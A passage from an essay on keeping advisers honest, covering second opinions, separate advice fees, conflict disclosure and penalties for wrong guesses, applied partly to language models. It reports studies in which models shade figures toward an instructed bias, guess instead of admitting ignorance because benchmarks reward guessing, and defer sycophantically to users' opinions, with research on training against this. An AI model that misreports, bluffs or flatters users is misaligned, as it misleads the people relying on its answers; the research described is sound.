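A second opinion can also raise d straight away, because advisers who contradict each other can't both be right. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) works out when this is enough to keep advisers honest. In its model, two experts share a goal that differs from the client's. Each openly chooses what to investigate, sees the result in private and reports to the client. If both chose the same investigation, they saw the same result, so the client knows that someone has lied if their reports differ. He doesn't know who, but he can respond with a decision that both experts dislike.

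In one example, the client starts out 45% sure of some claim. The experts' findings, if reported honestly, will leave him either 30% or 60% sure, with equal probability. A single expert would gain by misreporting either result. But when there are two experts and their reports conflict, the client acts as if he were 40% sure. That is worse for the experts than the truth in either case, so both report honestly.

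The experts are honest only about an investigation they chose to suit themselves. In the same example, if an investigation settled the question completely, they would not report it honestly, because they would dislike what the client did with the answer.

The model also assumes that investigating costs nothing and that the client can see what each expert chose to investigate. An uninformed consultant profits because his clients can't see that he investigated nothing. Two such consultants may well agree, since both repeat the consensus.

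As an invented example, suppose there are two possible recommendations and uninformed consultants give the conventional one 90% of the time. Two of them would agree 82% of the time. If informed consultants work independently and are each right 80% of the time, two of them would agree only 68% of the time. Trustees who took agreement as a sign of knowledge would trust the uninformed pair more. They would also be more likely to suspect an informed consultant of a mistake, which would narrow the gap between informed and uninformed consultants' risks of losing the business.

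Atakan and colleagues argue that comparing reports can't expose misleading advice if the experts' information is unrelated. A second consultant might help more if the trustees paid him to look for what the first had missed, instead of asking him for another recommendation. He would then have a reason to go beyond the arguments everybody knows.

### Changing what the client pays for

Some measures affect p, the price. The simplest is to stop advisers from selling what they recommend. Emons and Lenhard (2023), in *The Economics of Advice*, give the example of doctors, who prescribe drugs that a pharmacist sells. The doctor earns the same whichever drug she prescribes, and the pharmacist can't sell a drug that the doctor hasn't prescribed. The arrangement fails if the two collude. It is also wasteful where one person can advise and sell more cheaply than two, as in a bicycle shop.

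Emons and Lenhard propose that such shops charge separately for advice. Suppose a shop with no competitors sells three bicycles, which cost it 0, 10 and 30. The bicycle that suits a customer best is worth 75 to him on average, but he doesn't know which one it is. One picked blindly is worth 50 to him. The shop can tell immediately which one suits him best.

Customers will believe the shop's advice about all three bicycles only if it earns the same on each. They will pay at most 75 for the most expensive one, so the shop can earn no more than 45 on each sale. It earns more, about 56 per customer, by being honest only with customers who need the middle bicycle and steering everyone else to the cheapest. But if it sells every bicycle at cost and charges 62 for advice, it earns even more and has no reason to mislead anyone. If shops compete, the advice fee falls to zero and customers keep the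 gain.

People dislike paying for advice. Emons and Lenhard cite an online experiment in which 20–30% of participants were unreasonably averse to an up-front fee, and report that Finnish consumers refused to pay high fees after a ban on commissions.

A more important difficulty for uninformed advice is that the shop in this model learns what the customer needs at no cost. Separating advice from sale removes the reason to recommend the wrong product, but it doesn't change c or k. For example, barring doctors from selling drugs gives them no more reason to read about those drugs.

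Clients could instead hold back part of the price until they know how good the advice was. Angelova and Regner (2017), in *Can a Bonus Overcome Moral Hazard?*, tested a voluntary form of this with 480 people. Advisers knew which of four options would earn their client 10 tokens, but they would earn twice as much themselves if the client chose a different option that gave the client 5. In some versions of the experiment, clients could pay a bonus after seeing the result.

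The bonus made honest advice more common only when clients could also recognise advisers they had met before or choose between advisers. It seems to have worked only when clients had several chances to return a favour. Clients also learned the result at the end of each round, whereas a pension fund would have to hold the bonus back for decades until the result was known.

### Disclosing conflicts of interest

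Another approach is to leave the adviser's pay alone and tell the client about it. American rules require drug manufacturers to report their payments to doctors and require investment advisers to disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure is meant to lead clients to discount biased advice or go elsewhere, which would reduce n for advisers with conflicts.

Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can make matters worse. In the coin-jar experiment described earlier, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore told some guessers that their adviser earned more if they guessed high. Advisers whose conflict was disclosed exaggerated more. The guessers discounted the advice, but too little to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated to counter the discount they expected, and also felt freer to mislead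 someone who had been warned.

Suppose a house is worth 100 and an adviser who benefits from high valuations says 110. A trusting buyer overestimates the value by 10. After the conflict of interest is disclosed, the buyer subtracts 10 from the adviser's figure, but the adviser now says 125, so the buyer overestimates by 15.

AI advisers might respond differently. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight language models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to send a message about it to a reader who wanted to know it. Under their instructions, the models would do best if the reader's estimate was too high by a certain amount, the bias. In theory, a reader who knows about the bias won't believe an exact figure, so the adviser can credibly give only a rough range. With a bias of 0.12, the adviser can credibly say at most whether the number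 is above or below 0.26.

The models typically simply added the bias to the true number, so a model with a bias of 0.12 would report 0.50 as 0.62. They did almost the same thing whether they were told to be honest or to maximise their own payoff. Disclosing the bias would work very well with such an adviser, because a reader could subtract it and recover the true number. A reader who took the message at face value would be wrong by the full 0.12.

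Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that honesty was also the profitable choice in their experiment. Their simulated reader had learned from many messages how to correct for the bias, so a vague message would have made its estimate less accurate, which would have hurt the adviser too. The experiment doesn't show what these models would do when vagueness is more profitable. The models also knew the number, so the experiment tests how they respond to a conflict of interest, not to ignorance.

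An uninformed consultant on a fixed fee can comply with any rule that requires advisers to disclose conflicts of interest, because he has none. Clients would learn more if he disclosed what he had read and how long he had spent on their case, although they would struggle to check this.

### Finding out whether the question had an answer

In Backus and Little's model, checking whether the question had an answer can make experts admit ignorance, but checking only their answers can't. The difference comes from incompetent experts, who never know the answer and can't tell whether anyone does.

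Suppose that 80% of experts are competent and that 30% of questions have an answer. The client later learns whether her question had an answer, but never learns the answer itself. The table shows the probability she then assigns to the expert being competent.

| | Question had an answer (30%) | Question had no answer (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert says "I don't know" | 0% | 80% | 56% |
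| Expert guesses | 100% | 0% | 30% |

When a question has no answer, a competent expert says so, and anyone who claims to have an answer is bluffing. An incompetent expert therefore does better to admit that he doesn't know. But if 60% of questions have answers, he averages 32% by admitting it and 60% by guessing, so he guesses.

In general, if g is the share of competent experts and a is the share of questions with answers, every expert is honest when

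a ≤ g / (1 + g).

Above the limit, which is 44% here, incompetent experts guess some of the time, and above 56% they always guess. Past 56%, only competent experts say "I don't know", so saying it proves competence. Making questions easier can lead to worse decisions, because incompetent experts guess more often and clients learn less from any answer.

This measure raises d for advisers who bluff but not for those who know the limits of their field. It suits pension advice unusually well because trustees will wait forty years to learn whether a forecast was right, but another expert can tell them now whether existing research supports any forecast over that period. Backus and Little compare this to peer review, in which experts judge whether a project is feasible without attempting it themselves. The condition for honesty is also easy to meet if few questions about the distant future have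 answers.

The reviewer has to be competent, which brings back some of the problems with second opinions. The model takes competence as given, so it explains how to get uninformed experts to admit their ignorance but not how to get them to study. Clients also have to accept the admission. If they take their business to someone who sounds sure, as the interviewers at McKinsey feared, the fall in n will cancel what honest advisers gain in reputation.

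### Penalising wrong guesses

An examiner can penalize a wrong answer more than no answer, which Backus and Little's client can't do. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers should do this when they test their models. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

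"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes much of models' guessing to the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests reviewed in the paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth might still have scored such an admission below an answer containing invented facts.

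Their alternative gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold stated in the question. A model that is right with probability q scores on average

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if q is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should admit that it doesn't know.

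The rule can also make study more worthwhile. Suppose a question has two possible answers. An adviser who hasn't studied has a 50% chance of guessing right, and study raises this to 95%.

| Threshold, t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Average score after study | Gain from study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary test) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
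| 75% | 3 | −1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last two rows, the adviser who hasn't studied scores 0 by saying "I don't know", so the gain from studying is measured from 0. If the effort of studying is equivalent to losing 0.6 points, he will study at a threshold of 50% or 75%. He won't study for an ordinary test, where guessing earns too many points, or at a threshold of 90%, where even an informed adviser loses much of his score to occasional mistakes.

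Some school examinations have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in every question, so no one has to guess how cautious to be. They also want the penalty built into the leading tests, because they argue that a separate test for invented facts would do little if a model that guesses still scores highest on all the others.

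Models still differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm measures the share that got a wrong answer instead of an admission of ignorance. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, the firm had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences would mean little, but differences this large suggest that guessing depends a good deal on how developers train a model.

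A model with a high rate can still be well informed. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers on the same test than any model except Claude Fable 5.2. It is an informed adviser, but it often answers questions that are beyond its knowledge.

Suppose one model answers 60 questions in 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, which is about 24 wrong answers. Another answers only 50 correctly but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, or 2 questions. An ordinary test counts only correct answers, so the first model scores higher, 60 to 50. If each wrong answer subtracts a point, the second scores higher, 48 to 36. A company that advertises the number of correct answers has reason to let its model guess.

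Penalizing wrong answers requires someone who knows the right ones, so nobody can grade a forty-year pension strategy this way. Training a model to admit ignorance on questions with known answers might also make it more honest about other questions, but Kalai and colleagues propose the penalty without testing that.

### Training without an answer key

In 2004, Drazen Prelec devised the *Bayesian truth serum*, a method for surveying people that rewards honest answers even if nobody knows which are correct. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. The idea is that anyone who sincerely believes something has a little private evidence that others believe it too, so honest answers tend to be more common than the group expects.

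Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score to train language models to stop giving in to users. For each true-or-false question, a model produced 64 responses after reading the user's opinion. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how common the answer "true" would be. Part of its reward was

ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share),

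and the rest depended on how accurate its prediction was. If all the responses predict an even split but 70% of them answer "true", that answer earns 0.34 from this part and "false" earns −0.51. A response that merely repeats the user's opinion reveals nothing about what the model believes. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large enough group, such responses earn less on average than honest ones.

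In a test of the method on a small model with three billion parameters, the user's opinion changed the model's answer to 23% of questions before training and only 4% afterwards. Its accuracy when users stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. The method worked about as well as training on the correct answers, but took far more computing power than other methods. The main test had only 100 questions and each version was trained once, so the exact figures could easily vary.

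In the profit calculation, this training weakens the link between agreement and reward that gives an agreeable adviser its advantage in n. It doesn't change c, because the score rewards a model for reporting what it believes, whether or not that is true. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a warning by Denisov-Blanch and others that polling models for a consensus can amplify their shared misconceptions. Their own score doesn't reward agreement as such, since a unanimous group that correctly predicts its own unanimity earns zero. But a zero reward doesn't correct errors either, so if all 64 responses confidently give the same wrong answer, the model learns nothing from that question.
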